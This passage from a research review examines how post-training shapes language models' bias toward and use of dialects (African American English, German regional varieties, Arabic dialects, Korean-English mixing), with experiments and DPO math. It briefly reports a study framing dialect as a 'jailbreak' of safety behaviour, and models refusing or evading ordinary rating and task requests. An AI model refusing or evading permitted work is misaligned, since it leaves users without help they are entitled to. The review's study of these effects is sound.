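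The scores for jobs are closer to what Hofmann and colleagues found. When the prompt named a person's race, high-prestige jobs were about 10% less likely for Black people than for white people in the base model, but 22% more likely in the Instruct version. When the prompt contained only AAE, the same jobs went from 5% to 14% less likely. The gap between unfavourable and favourable overt traits, however, stayed at 0.18 after Meta's training. All the overt scores depend on a handful of words for race, so they are less reliable than the covert ones.

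### Newer models and other dialects

Later studies confirm that finished models still judge dialect speakers unfavourably, and not only in English. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) summarises work by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues on ten models, including GPT-5, and seven regional varieties, such as Bavarian and Low German. The models tended to describe dialect writers as "uneducated" or "rural" and to match them with farm work or anger-management workshops. People usually see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models more often gave that trait to speakers of Standard German. The bias persisted when the researchers compared dialect with Standard German containing artificial errors, and it was stronger in larger models of the same family.

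The bias also grew when the prompt said that the person wrote in a dialect. This seems to conflict with the idea that post-training removes bias from what a model says openly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found something similar in English. They asked three post-trained models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, either one at a time or in pairs of African American English and Standard American English. When the tweets were paired, labelling the dialects widened the differences between their ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model.

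Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the findings of Hofmann and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing any dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed the models a tweet and named its dialect. A model could have learned to speak well of "Black people" without learning anything about the label "AAVE". Labels also did not consistently increase the bias when the models rated one tweet at a time.

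The main finding is that direct comparison makes the bias worse. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52% when the model rated both tweets together. In these pairs, it rated the SAE tweets 3.3 for articulation and the AAE tweets 1.8, but rated them almost equally for determination. This matters for hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants against each other. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. The main Llama model refused to rate about 40% of single tweets but only 11% of pairs, so its two sets of scores cover different texts.

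The models rated the content of the tweets, not their authors, and some of the differences may come from punctuation. One AAE tweet ends "its about to go down nite nite", and its SAE version has an apostrophe, full stops and standard spelling. A low score for articulation is therefore weaker evidence of stereotyping than a low score for intelligence. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the AAE tweets 0.6 points lower for intelligence.

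The same team tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. The training did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings, where the gap narrowed for only four of the 12 traits and widened for the other eight, including intelligence and laziness.

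*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares how two post-trained models treat users who state their identity and users who only write in a dialect. Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete a task far more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the instructions were in AAE. It failed about as often with AAE instructions (116 times) as with plain SAE ones (95 times), so the stated identity was the unusual condition. The paper calls the gap between identity and dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety behaviour, but nearly all the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than refusals on safety grounds. Replies to AAE were slightly more negative than replies to SAE. The results fit the idea that safety training makes models react more to words for race than to dialect, though the study used only one AAE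 instruction and no base models.

### Dialect, prestige and race in housing decisions

AAE and SAE differ in both prestige and the race people associate with them, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these differences. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English, which has high status in Nigeria, and Nigerian Pidgin, which does not. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in all four varieties and asked them to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Their paper won a best paper award at the AIES conference in October 2026, as Smith reports in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026).

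Negative adjectives were more likely after AAE (average score 0.15) and Pidgin (0.12) than after SAE, and less likely after Nigerian Standard English (−0.17). The stereotypes also differed, with "shady" rising most for AAE speakers as neighbours and "foreign" more than doubling in probability for Pidgin speakers. A single penalty for low-prestige language would not produce this difference. The favourable scores for Nigerian Standard English suggest that prestige also matters, but a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and may have made them more formal than the SAE tweets.

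The overall effects were modest. Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the scores moved when they replaced the dialect text with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue, and the shifts from dialect were only 3% to 51% larger. Their better evidence is that negative adjectives became more likely for AAE-speaking roommates in all ten models.

They also suggest that models associate worse traits with varieties they predict less well, and report a correlation of 0.92 between the two. That figure is based on only four points, one for each variety. The suggestion also fits poorly with the earlier finding that larger models predict AAE better but show stronger stereotypes about its speakers.

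### Introduced, hidden or left alone

Post-training did not introduce this bias. GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 all had it without any training on human feedback, and the base version of Llama 3 had a weaker form.

There is moderate evidence that post-training hides bias against dialect speakers, in the sense that tests that name race give more favourable results than tests that use dialect. Overt stereotypes improved between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but covert ones did not. The same happened with Llama 3's associations with high-prestige jobs, but not with its associations with traits. Post-training could hide bias in this sense without anyone intending it to.

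Post-training left covert bias roughly unchanged in the released models, but this doesn't hold as a general rule. In the one experiment that controlled the training, DPO widened the covert gap for both traits and jobs. Meta's much longer post-training left smaller gaps than that DPO run, though still slightly larger than in the base model. The direction of the change seems to depend on the training recipe, and none of the recipes tested removed the bias.

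A better test would apply matched-guise probing to every OLMo checkpoint with the same plain prompts. Abdullah and Orji left the comparison of base and tuned models for future work, though their ten models include both.

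## Arabic dialects and mixed-language users

Arabic is a stronger test of whether post-training favours standard language, because its written standard is much further from everyday speech than SAE is from AAE. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on open Arabic models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, uses the term "diglossia", which the linguist Charles Ferguson applied to Arabic in 1959. In a diglossic society, people speak one variety in daily life and use another for writing and formal occasions. Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect, such as Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, and learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) later, mostly at school.

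*AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) gives the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in MSA, Egyptian and Jordanian Arabic, and the three versions have no word in common. The paper also cites an estimate that Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. Unlike SAE, MSA has no native speakers, so it isn't the home language of a dominant group. It still carries status because people learn it through education, and many with little schooling never master it. They may struggle to follow a chatbot that always answers in MSA.

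### Base and post-trained models in eight dialects

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models in the dialects of Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Syria. They measured four abilities separately.

| Ability | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Staying in or producing the right dialect | Requests written in the dialect, and English requests that name it |
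| Understanding the dialect | Translation into English, and ratings of whether replies do what the user asked |
| Writing it well | Translation from English, and ratings of fluency |
| Telling it apart from MSA | Translation between the dialect and MSA |

For the requests in dialect, they took everyday phrases, encyclopedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics and combined them with instructions such as "Reply to this thread", which native speakers had translated. Two classifiers then scored each reply $y$:

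$$\text{ADI2}(y) = \text{ALDi}(y) \times \text{NADI}_C(y)$$

ALDi estimates how dialectal the reply is, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for pure dialect. $\text{NADI}_C$ is the estimated probability that its Arabic comes from country $C$. The reply's score is the product of the two, so a reply to an Egyptian user with an ALDi of 0.6 and a $\text{NADI}_{\text{Egypt}}$ of 0.7 scores 0.42. Many sentences are equally natural in neighbouring countries, so even a native speaker's reply could score well below 1. The researchers therefore also calculated a version that accepts any dialect from the right region.

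The nine models included base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of two Cohere models, Command-R and Command-R+. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere. For both Cohere models, the base version stayed in the user's dialect more than the post-trained one. But both versions of Llama 3.1 were among the three best performers, and the post-trained one reached the highest average dialectness in the study, 61% for Egyptian tweets. So post-training can reduce dialect in Arabic, but it doesn't always. In English, by contrast, AAE almost disappeared from the replies of every post-trained model that Kou and colleagues traced.

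As in the English comparisons, the Cohere base models may have stayed in dialect only because they were continuing the user's text. The researchers removed copied text before calculating the scores, but they did not require human raters to penalise copying. They acknowledge that copying partly explains why the raters found the Command-R+ base model more faithful to the dialect than the post-trained version. The base model also often failed to do what the user asked. The comparison does not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

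When models failed to match the dialect, they usually wrote MSA rather than the wrong dialect. The dialectness of replies correlated at 0.91 with the combined score, though some correlation is inevitable because dialectness is one of the score's two factors. The researchers also read replies and found that most were pure MSA and a few were more dialectal. More dialectal requests got somewhat more dialectal replies (a correlation of 0.31), but even heavily dialectal requests didn't always get dialectal replies.

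### Understanding, producing and five examples

All the post-trained models scored higher when translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect. Robinson and colleagues take this as evidence that models understand dialects better than they produce them. The scores are a poor basis for that comparison, because they are based on overlap with a reference translation and Arabic dialects have no fixed spelling. A good translation into Egyptian Arabic may therefore match the reference badly.

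The human ratings are better evidence. Two speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic judged answers to 50 prompts per model. GPT-4o and Command-R+ mostly did what the user asked, in fluent Arabic, but seldom in the right dialect. Answers that were more dialectal were not significantly less fluent, though a sample this small could miss a modest decline. Translation between Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects was much weaker, often scoring no better than the original sentence left unchanged. The models may therefore have learned each variety without reliably learning how they differ.

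Naming the dialect in an English request did not help much. GPT-4o was the only model to score above 13%, and only for half of the dialects. In one conversation, a researcher wrote to GPT-4o in Egyptian Arabic and asked it in the third message to stop using Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The next reply began with three Egyptian words and then went back to MSA. Only the seventh reply was mostly Egyptian.

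Adding examples to the prompt worked better. Robinson and colleagues gave Command-R+ five sample requests and replies, and its scores rose for every type of text, whether the request was in dialect or in English. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so the model must have kept some ability to write in dialect after post-training. As with AAE, post-training changed the model's default more than its ability. But the researchers tried this on only one model, and a user or developer would have to supply the examples.

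### Newer Arabic models trained on dialect

Developers of Arabic models now add dialect data to post-training. The SFT data for *Jais 2* includes 458,000 examples in Moroccan Arabic and 1.85 million in Egyptian Arabic, in both Arabic and Latin script. The developers translated some of these from English instruction data. They also turned about 613,000 translation pairs, which cover other dialects too, into requests that name the target language. Those examples teach a model to write in a dialect when asked, but not necessarily to reply in the dialect a user writes in.

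*Jais 3* (2026), released in November, contains more examples of the second kind. Its SFT run used 1.37 million questions and answers about the 22 countries of the Arab League, roughly 70% of them in the relevant country's dialect. Dialect sets made up 18% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens in the pool of data the developers drew from. The run used a small part of the general chat data that dominates the pool, so dialect probably made up a larger share of the data used in the run.

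The last stage, RLVR, has no reward for answering in the user's dialect. Its tasks are mathematics, code, following instructions, grammatical analysis and adding vowel marks. People mostly learn those last two skills for standard Arabic, so this stage could conceivably push the model back toward MSA.

The developers of *Jais 3* have released checkpoints from every stage, so anyone could run the *AL-QASIDA* requests on each one and see where dialect use rises or falls. But *Jais 3* started from K2 Horizon, which had already been through post-training, so the first checkpoint would need to be an earlier version of K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon's developers have released some of those too.

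The same report also shows that filtering can remove dialect text before training begins. A filter for offensive words matched parts of ordinary words, such as the word for "customer". Correcting the filter restored 76% of the dialect documents it had removed.

A smaller experiment suggests that a little dialect data is not enough. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that further SFT on Arabic dialogues moderately improved the fluency and terminology of Google's Gemma 2 9B, but its register scores remained low. It still did worse than models built for Arabic without this extra training. Because Gemma had already been tuned, the experiment tests a remedy for the default but does not test what caused it.

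### Users who mix Korean and English

Bilingual people often mix two languages in a message without saying which one they want the reply in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies how models respond to this mixing, called code-switching. One of its prompts asks in English why people do warm-up sets before the main exercise, but gives "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. The sentence's grammar is English, so the user presumably expects an English answer.

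In longer prompts, the instruction is in one language and the attached text is in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for edits to an English draft wants English. Three native speakers of each language labelled each prompt with the language they would expect in the reply, and the researchers kept prompts on which at least two agreed. For over 92% of the short prompts, annotators said a reply in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language next time.

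The researchers then compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3, all with 32 billion parameters. After SFT and preference training, both families shifted toward Korean, so they replied in the right language more often when the user expected Korean and less often when the user expected English. The RLVR versions replied in English more often than the preference-tuned ones, which partly reversed the shift.

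The effect of RLVR is easier to isolate for OLMo, because its final version is the DPO version with RLVR added. Qwen's RLVR model, QwQ, is a separate reasoning model rather than a later stage of the same assistant. The initial shift toward Korean combines the effects of SFT and preference training. It may also partly reflect how base models treat a prompt, since a base model that continues an English sentence will tend to write English.

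When a prompt specified the response language, the finished models almost always used it, so lack of ability doesn't explain the wrong choices. Without that instruction, GPT-5.1 answered in English for only 24% of the short prompts with English grammar and Korean words. The bias also appeared when the inserted words were Chinese or Indonesian. Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English, so the bias doesn't require a change of script.

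Post-training also caused characters from unrelated scripts to appear in the middle of replies. In one Korean reply, OLMo wrote part of the word for "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters. The table gives the share of replies with such characters, excluding Chinese characters, which can be legitimate in Korean.

| Main language of the prompt | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | RLVR version |
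|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | OLMo | 0.24% | 1.88% | 7.77% | 10.25% |
| Korean | Qwen | 0.24% | – | 2.00% | 9.42% |
| English | OLMo | 0.38% | 0.64% | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| English | Qwen | 0.26% | – | 0.26% | 0.51% |

The increase was largest for prompts in Korean, and for OLMo most of it came during DPO. Longer replies are more likely to contain a stray character, so differences in length could account for some of the increase.

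### Prestige, training data and the user's language

English has high status in South Korea and makes up far more of most models' training data than Korean does. Yet SFT and preference training made replies to mixed prompts less English in both model families, which suggests that post-training doesn't always favour the most prestigious or best-represented language.

A better explanation may be that post-training teaches models to answer in the user's language, which they identify from crude cues. Oh and colleagues found that tuned models replied in Korean more often when a larger share of the prompt was in Korean letters or when its last word was Korean. They suggest that mixed-language prompts in the training data may mostly have non-English answers. If so, a few Korean words would be enough for a model to treat the user as a Korean speaker.

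The same tendency might explain why some chatbots answer in Nigerian Pidgin but not in AAE. If so, models would treat Egyptian Arabic like AAE, as part of a larger language, and answer in that language's standard form, MSA.

The Korean results therefore count against a general push toward prestige, but not against a push toward the standard variety within each language, because Oh and colleagues recorded only whether replies were in Korean or English, not whether the Korean was formal or regional. RLVR may also work differently from the earlier stages. Oh and colleagues suspect that it favours English because it rewards only correct results, which models produce most reliably in English. If so, this one stage would push toward the best-represented language.

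Preference training can also have the opposite effect. Oh and colleagues gave the DPO version of OLMo another round of DPO on 1,079 pairs of answers to short mixed-language prompts, in which the preferred answer was in the prompt's main language. The share of correct English replies to English prompts with Korean words rose from 57% to 66%. For English prompts with Chinese words, which were not in the training data, it rose from 32% to 49%.

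The gains were less consistent on the longer prompts. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% when the instruction was in Korean and the text in English, but fell from 48% to 44% when the languages were reversed. Still, about a thousand pairs were enough to considerably change which language the model chose, so the direction of the bias seems to depend more on the examples than on DPO itself.

A comparison in a third language would help, but usable base models are hard to find. Milička and colleagues tried to compare base and tuned models in Czech, but neither Llama 3.1 nor OpenAI's older base model wrote usable text. The only substitute they had was GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that continues text, but OpenAI had already trained that model on human feedback.

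## Why training on mostly standard text would produce the default

About a thousand examples were enough to change which language OLMo used with bilingual users. The default to standard English may therefore depend less on the training method than on the training text, nearly all of which is standard. Researchers have proposed several ways such text could produce the default, and most do not require anyone to dislike dialect.

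### Copying standard answers

SFT on standard answers teaches a model to write standard English, however the user writes. Many of the example answers come from older chatbots. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the SFT data for the Instruct version of OLMo 3 drew on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 answered AAE tweets almost entirely in SAE, so a model trained on its answers could learn to do the same, even if its developers never made a decision about dialect.

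Training a model to copy example answers can change its style without changing much of its text. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples, and suggested that tuning mostly teaches a model which format to use. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2 and its chat version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token.

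The two models ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's first choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the start of "Remember". The models differed most at the beginning of an answer. Two other pairs, in which the tuned model had received only SFT, gave similar results.

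Later work also suggests that the opening words influence the rest of an answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an example in which the opening "To find" changed the style of the whole answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a small tuned model supplied stylistic words such as "Sure" to a 70-billion-parameter base model. A few such words were enough to narrow the base model's continuations to the range typical of tuned models.

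None of this work concerns dialect, but it suggests that SFT could set the variety of a reply simply by changing its opening words. Text that opens with "Thank you for reaching out!" usually continues in standard English, so a base model given that opening will probably do the same.

However, the token comparison cannot show how much dialect SFT removes, because it covers only words the tuned model wrote. Suppose that after "your sister, who", a base model gives "keeps" a probability of 60% and "keep" 30%, and tuning changes these to 99% and almost zero. Lin and colleagues' method would count that position as unchanged, since "keeps" was the first choice both times.

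If imitation explains the default, models should lose dialect during SFT, and SFT on dialect answers should restore it. Base models do write less AAE after SFT, but only when compared with prompt formats in which they wrote some AAE to begin with. There is little evidence on whether SFT on dialect answers restores dialect. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on replies that matched the user's dialect, then trained it with DPO on standard answers. The model's convergence toward the user's dialect did not increase, but the DPO could have undone the effect of the fine-tuning.

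### How little dialect the preference data contain

Preference training could directly teach a model to avoid dialect if the data included many pairs in which the worse answer was the one in dialect. To check, Kou and colleagues searched the public preference data of OLMo-2-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B for prompts with at least one of the AAE or Singlish grammatical features that their detectors could count reliably. The detectors flagged 0.81% of the prompts for each OLMo model and 0.64% for Tülu.

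Most of these hits were probably false. A language model checked eight and found real dialect in at most two. The rest included the phrase "or not" in lists of possible answers, and "gonna" where software had split it into "gon na". If a quarter of the hits are real, about one prompt in 500 contains a feature the detectors cover, though eight prompts are too few for a good estimate.

People rarely use these features with chatbots either. The AAE detectors flagged 0.50% of 162,842 opening messages from WildChat. The expert panel checked 13 of the flagged messages and confirmed three, rejecting 10 of the 11 supposed double negations. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of the messages contain one of the features (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.25%). The true share of AAE may be higher, because the detectors don't cover common features such as a missing "is". The sample also excluded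 messages that WildChat had marked as toxic, and toxicity detectors tend to flag harmless AAE.

On the prompts flagged for AAE, the preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same amount of AAE. In OLMo-2-7B's data, the amounts were equal in 87% of pairs, and the average difference in density was −0.007 (−0.022 to 0.005). The data therefore contain hardly any direct evidence that an AAE answer is better or worse than an SAE one. How a model treats dialect will depend mostly on what it learns from everything else in the data.

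Kou and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo-2-32B more responsive to AAE users and OLMo-2-7B less responsive, even though both models trained on the same prompts, with the same share flagged and the same near tie between answers. They write that DPO's preference for matching British spelling over AAE "arises from few dialect-bearing pairs", but the difference between the two models gives reason to doubt that those pairs determine it.

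Training can affect varieties differently even when the answers contain no dialect. When Kou and colleagues retrained OLMo-2-1B with 60,000 extra pairs, each with a dialect request and two standard answers, the gap between the model's convergence to prestige cues and its convergence to stigmatised varieties grew from 0.033 to 0.076.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Preference training can turn a slight preference for standard English into a strong one. For a single request, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

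$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution, which is also the starting point of DPO. It adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

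$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the logarithm of the probability gives

$$\log \pi^{*}(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every answer to the request. It cancels when we compare a standard answer $s$ with a dialect answer $d$:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(s)}{\pi^{*}(d)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d)}\; e^{\,(r(s)-r(d))/\beta}$$

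Training thus multiplies the original odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

Suppose the reference model answers an AAE speaker in SAE 80% of the time and in AAE 20%, odds of four to one. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that all answers in the same variety earn the same reward. The table shows how the best possible model would answer, both for this reference model and for one that writes AAE only 1% of the time. The second column gives the preference rate for each reward gap, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

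| Reward lead of SAE | How often raters prefer SAE | AAE after training, starting from 20% | AAE after training, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 0.37% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.17% | 0.007% |

If raters chose the SAE answer 55 times out of 100, training on their choices would reduce AAE from one reply in five to about one in thirty. The $\beta$ in this example is realistic. OLMo-2-1B's DPO recipe sets $\beta$ to 5 but averages log-probabilities over tokens, which for a 100-token answer is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.05 without averaging.

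The formula amplifies preferences in either direction. If AAE answers led by 0.1 instead, their share would rise from 20% to about 40%. So amplification explains how a preference could grow, but not why it would favour the standard.

If a base model never writes AAE, multiplying its output probabilities can neither add AAE nor remove it, whatever the reward gap. Most of the base models that Kou and colleagues tested wrote almost no AAE in the transcript format, so training had little to amplify. The mechanism could have had a larger effect in Granite 3.3, whose base version did write AAE, and on British spelling and casual SAE.

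Actual training may also stop well short of the optimum, and the formula does not describe every stage. For instance, the last stage of OLMo 3's training has no KL penalty.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters might prefer SAE answers simply because they are more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

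$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the request. The base model's probability for the answer serves as a measure of familiarity, and $\alpha$ is how much raters care about it. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

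Between two equally useful answers, training raises the odds to the power $\gamma$. If the model initially gives an SAE answer 80% probability and an AAE answer 20%, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, and the AAE answer's probability drops to 6%. With a $\gamma$ of 3, it drops to 1.5%.

Whether training favors Standard American English (SAE) over African American English (AAE) depends on the probability of each answer, not on the total for each variety. If the model divided 80% of its probability equally among four SAE answers and gave the other 20% to a single AAE answer, each answer would have a probability of 20% and training would change nothing. The exact wording of a typical AAE answer is less probable than that of a typical SAE answer, partly because people spell AAE in many different ways, so the AAE answer is at a disadvantage.

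To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in log-probability per token raised an answer's odds of being judged more helpful by 42% to 47%. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since more predictable wording can also be clearer.

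*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so AI judges may also favour familiar text.

The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates can give only a rough idea of the size of the effect on dialect. Yang found that base models gave AAE versions of reasoning problems a log-probability 0.56 nats per token lower than the SAE versions. If the same were true of answers, SAE would have a reward lead of 0.57 × 0.56, or about 0.32. Raters would choose SAE about 58% of the time, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1, training would reduce AAE from 20% of replies to about 1%. This is only an extrapolation, since the HelpSteer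 test did not compare dialects.

Typicality bias does not easily explain why Kou and colleagues found a negative matching bonus for AAE in nine of ten model families. If training raises every probability to the power $\gamma$, it strengthens any existing tendency to give AAE replies more probability when the user writes in AAE. The bonus should then be positive, if the model already adapts a little and an answer's real usefulness does not depend on the user's dialect. A preference for familiar text could still make AAE rarer for everyone, but something else must have made those models less responsive to AAE users in particular.

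*Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues, who found that tuned models asked for a random draw collapse onto one answer, and that the collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training, including SFT. SFT does not involve choosing between answers, so raters' preferences at the DPO stage cannot be the only cause.

### The voice of an assistant

The base models' replies in the transcript format suggest that these models already associate assistants with standard English. If so, a base model should reply in dialect more often when it plays a character other than an assistant.

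Base models can act as assistants with very little help. Lin and colleagues developed URIAL, a prompt with general instructions and as few as three example requests with answers. With this prompt and no further training, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outperformed the tuned versions on a set of 1,000 instructions.

But URIAL's examples provide a style as well as a role. Each answer begins by acknowledging the question, goes through detailed points and ends with a summary. The same base models might reply in AAE if the example answers were in AAE, much as five dialect examples made Command-R+ write more dialectal Arabic.

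The transcript experiment has a similar ambiguity, because the prompt both introduces an assistant and marks a change of speaker. Kou and colleagues did not test a transcript of two friends talking, which would change the speaker without mentioning an assistant. If the base model answered AAE in AAE there, the assistant role would be the likely cause of the standard replies in the original experiment. If it still wrote SAE, it may simply default to the more common variety when the speaker changes.

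The researchers gave a tuned model different identities, but each was an assistant. Describing OLMo-2-7B as an assistant from the relevant community raised convergence to British spelling from 0.058 to 0.136 but barely affected convergence to AAE. A model may therefore associate assistants with different national standards but only weakly with dialect. The researchers did not report the same test on the base model, so post-training could equally explain this difference.

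Changing the format may not be enough to restore variety after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues stopped OLMo 3 Think from writing out its reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. At every stage of training, the answers were about as similar to each other as they were with reasoning, with small exceptions for stories and precise instructions. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. However, they kept the chat template, and they cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that chat templates themselves reduce variety.

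The role also doesn't require standard English in every case, because several deployed chatbots partly answer Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin.

### Raters, guidelines and filters

People who label training data can introduce prejudice against AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that human labelers and toxicity detectors were more likely to mark AAE tweets as offensive. A filter based on such labels would remove harmless AAE from the training text, and a reward model trained on them could learn to treat AAE as a sign of harm. Filters can also remove dialect by accident, as the developers of *Jais 3* discovered.

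Developers rarely publish much about their raters, so it is hard to know how many speak a stigmatised dialect. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences for spoken and written answers, used US raters who were mostly white and mostly native English speakers. The paper warns that rewards based on such a group's preferences could "systematically devalue non-Western speech patterns, accents, or dialects". The concern is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether its raters marked dialect down.

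In the preference data that Kou and colleagues examined, raters had little opportunity to mark down AAE because the answers contained so little of it. Prejudice against AAE could still affect the people who write the example answers for SFT. It could also work through other stylistic features. Kou and colleagues cite studies in which preference models favoured longer answers, lists and bold text, and in which human and AI judges rated fluent answers above factually correct ones. A model that learns to write long, polished answers from these judgements may use less dialect, even if nobody compared an AAE answer with an SAE one.

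Written guidelines could matter as much as the raters' own attitudes. If guidelines tell raters to reward "correct grammar", even a rater who speaks AAE may mark an AAE answer down. If they tell raters to reward answers that suit the user's way of writing, raters might prefer the same answer. When an AI judge does the rating, as GPT-4 did for one of the datasets in *Verbalized Sampling*, its prompt serves as the guidelines. An experiment could test the effect of guidelines by giving two groups of raters the same answers with different instructions, but neither Mire and colleagues nor Kou and colleagues did this.

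Telling a chatbot to match its user's style might not help AAE speakers much, since such an instruction made OLMo-2-7B adapt to British spelling far more than to AAE. To cover dialects, a developer would probably have to name them and say when a reply in dialect is welcome.

### Which explanations the experiments can separate

The effect of the assistant role is the easiest to separate from the effect of post-training, because researchers can test it on base models. But the role cannot fully explain the loss of casual language and British spelling, because that loss usually continued during DPO, when the chat template did not change.

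Imitation is harder to separate from preference. The answers in DPO data are mostly in standard English, so training on them exposes the model to more of it, whatever raters liked about the better answer. Researchers could test the effect of this exposure by running SFT on only the preferred answers from a DPO dataset and comparing the result with DPO on the full pairs. If convergence fell equally in both, the decline could be explained without the comparison with rejected answers.

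Scarcity could mean too few dialect requests or too few dialect answers, and Kou and colleagues' retraining experiment separates the two. Adding 60,000 pairs of dialect requests and standard answers raised convergence to dialect features only from 0.001 to 0.005, so training on more dialect requests did little to make the model write dialect. Adding up to 5,000 pairs that ranked a standard answer above a dialect one did not change convergence. This is little evidence about the effect of direct penalties, because convergence was already too close to zero to fall noticeably.

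Familiarity and prejudice are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because AAE is both less common in training text and more stigmatised than SAE. Asking AAE speakers to rate the answers would not separate the two. AAE speakers are more used to AAE and probably less prejudiced against it, so both explanations predict that they would rate it higher than other people do.

A better test would include unusual wording that carries no stigma, such as old-fashioned literary English. Researchers could choose literary and AAE answers to which a base model assigns equally low probability, and have the same people compare each with a plain SAE version. Familiarity would be enough to explain the penalty if raters marked both down equally, but not if they marked down only the AAE. The closest existing result, the adjusted contrast between British spelling and AAE, measures what the model learned rather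 than what raters preferred.

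## Training models to answer in the user's dialect, and whether speakers want it

If DPO can make a model less responsive to its users, DPO with different preference data should be able to make it more responsive. Kou and colleagues tested this by retraining OLMo-2-1B on pairs in which the preferred reply was in the user's dialect. Whether developers should use such data depends partly on what speakers of a dialect want from a chatbot, and two studies have asked AAE speakers about this.

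### Adding pairs that prefer a dialect reply

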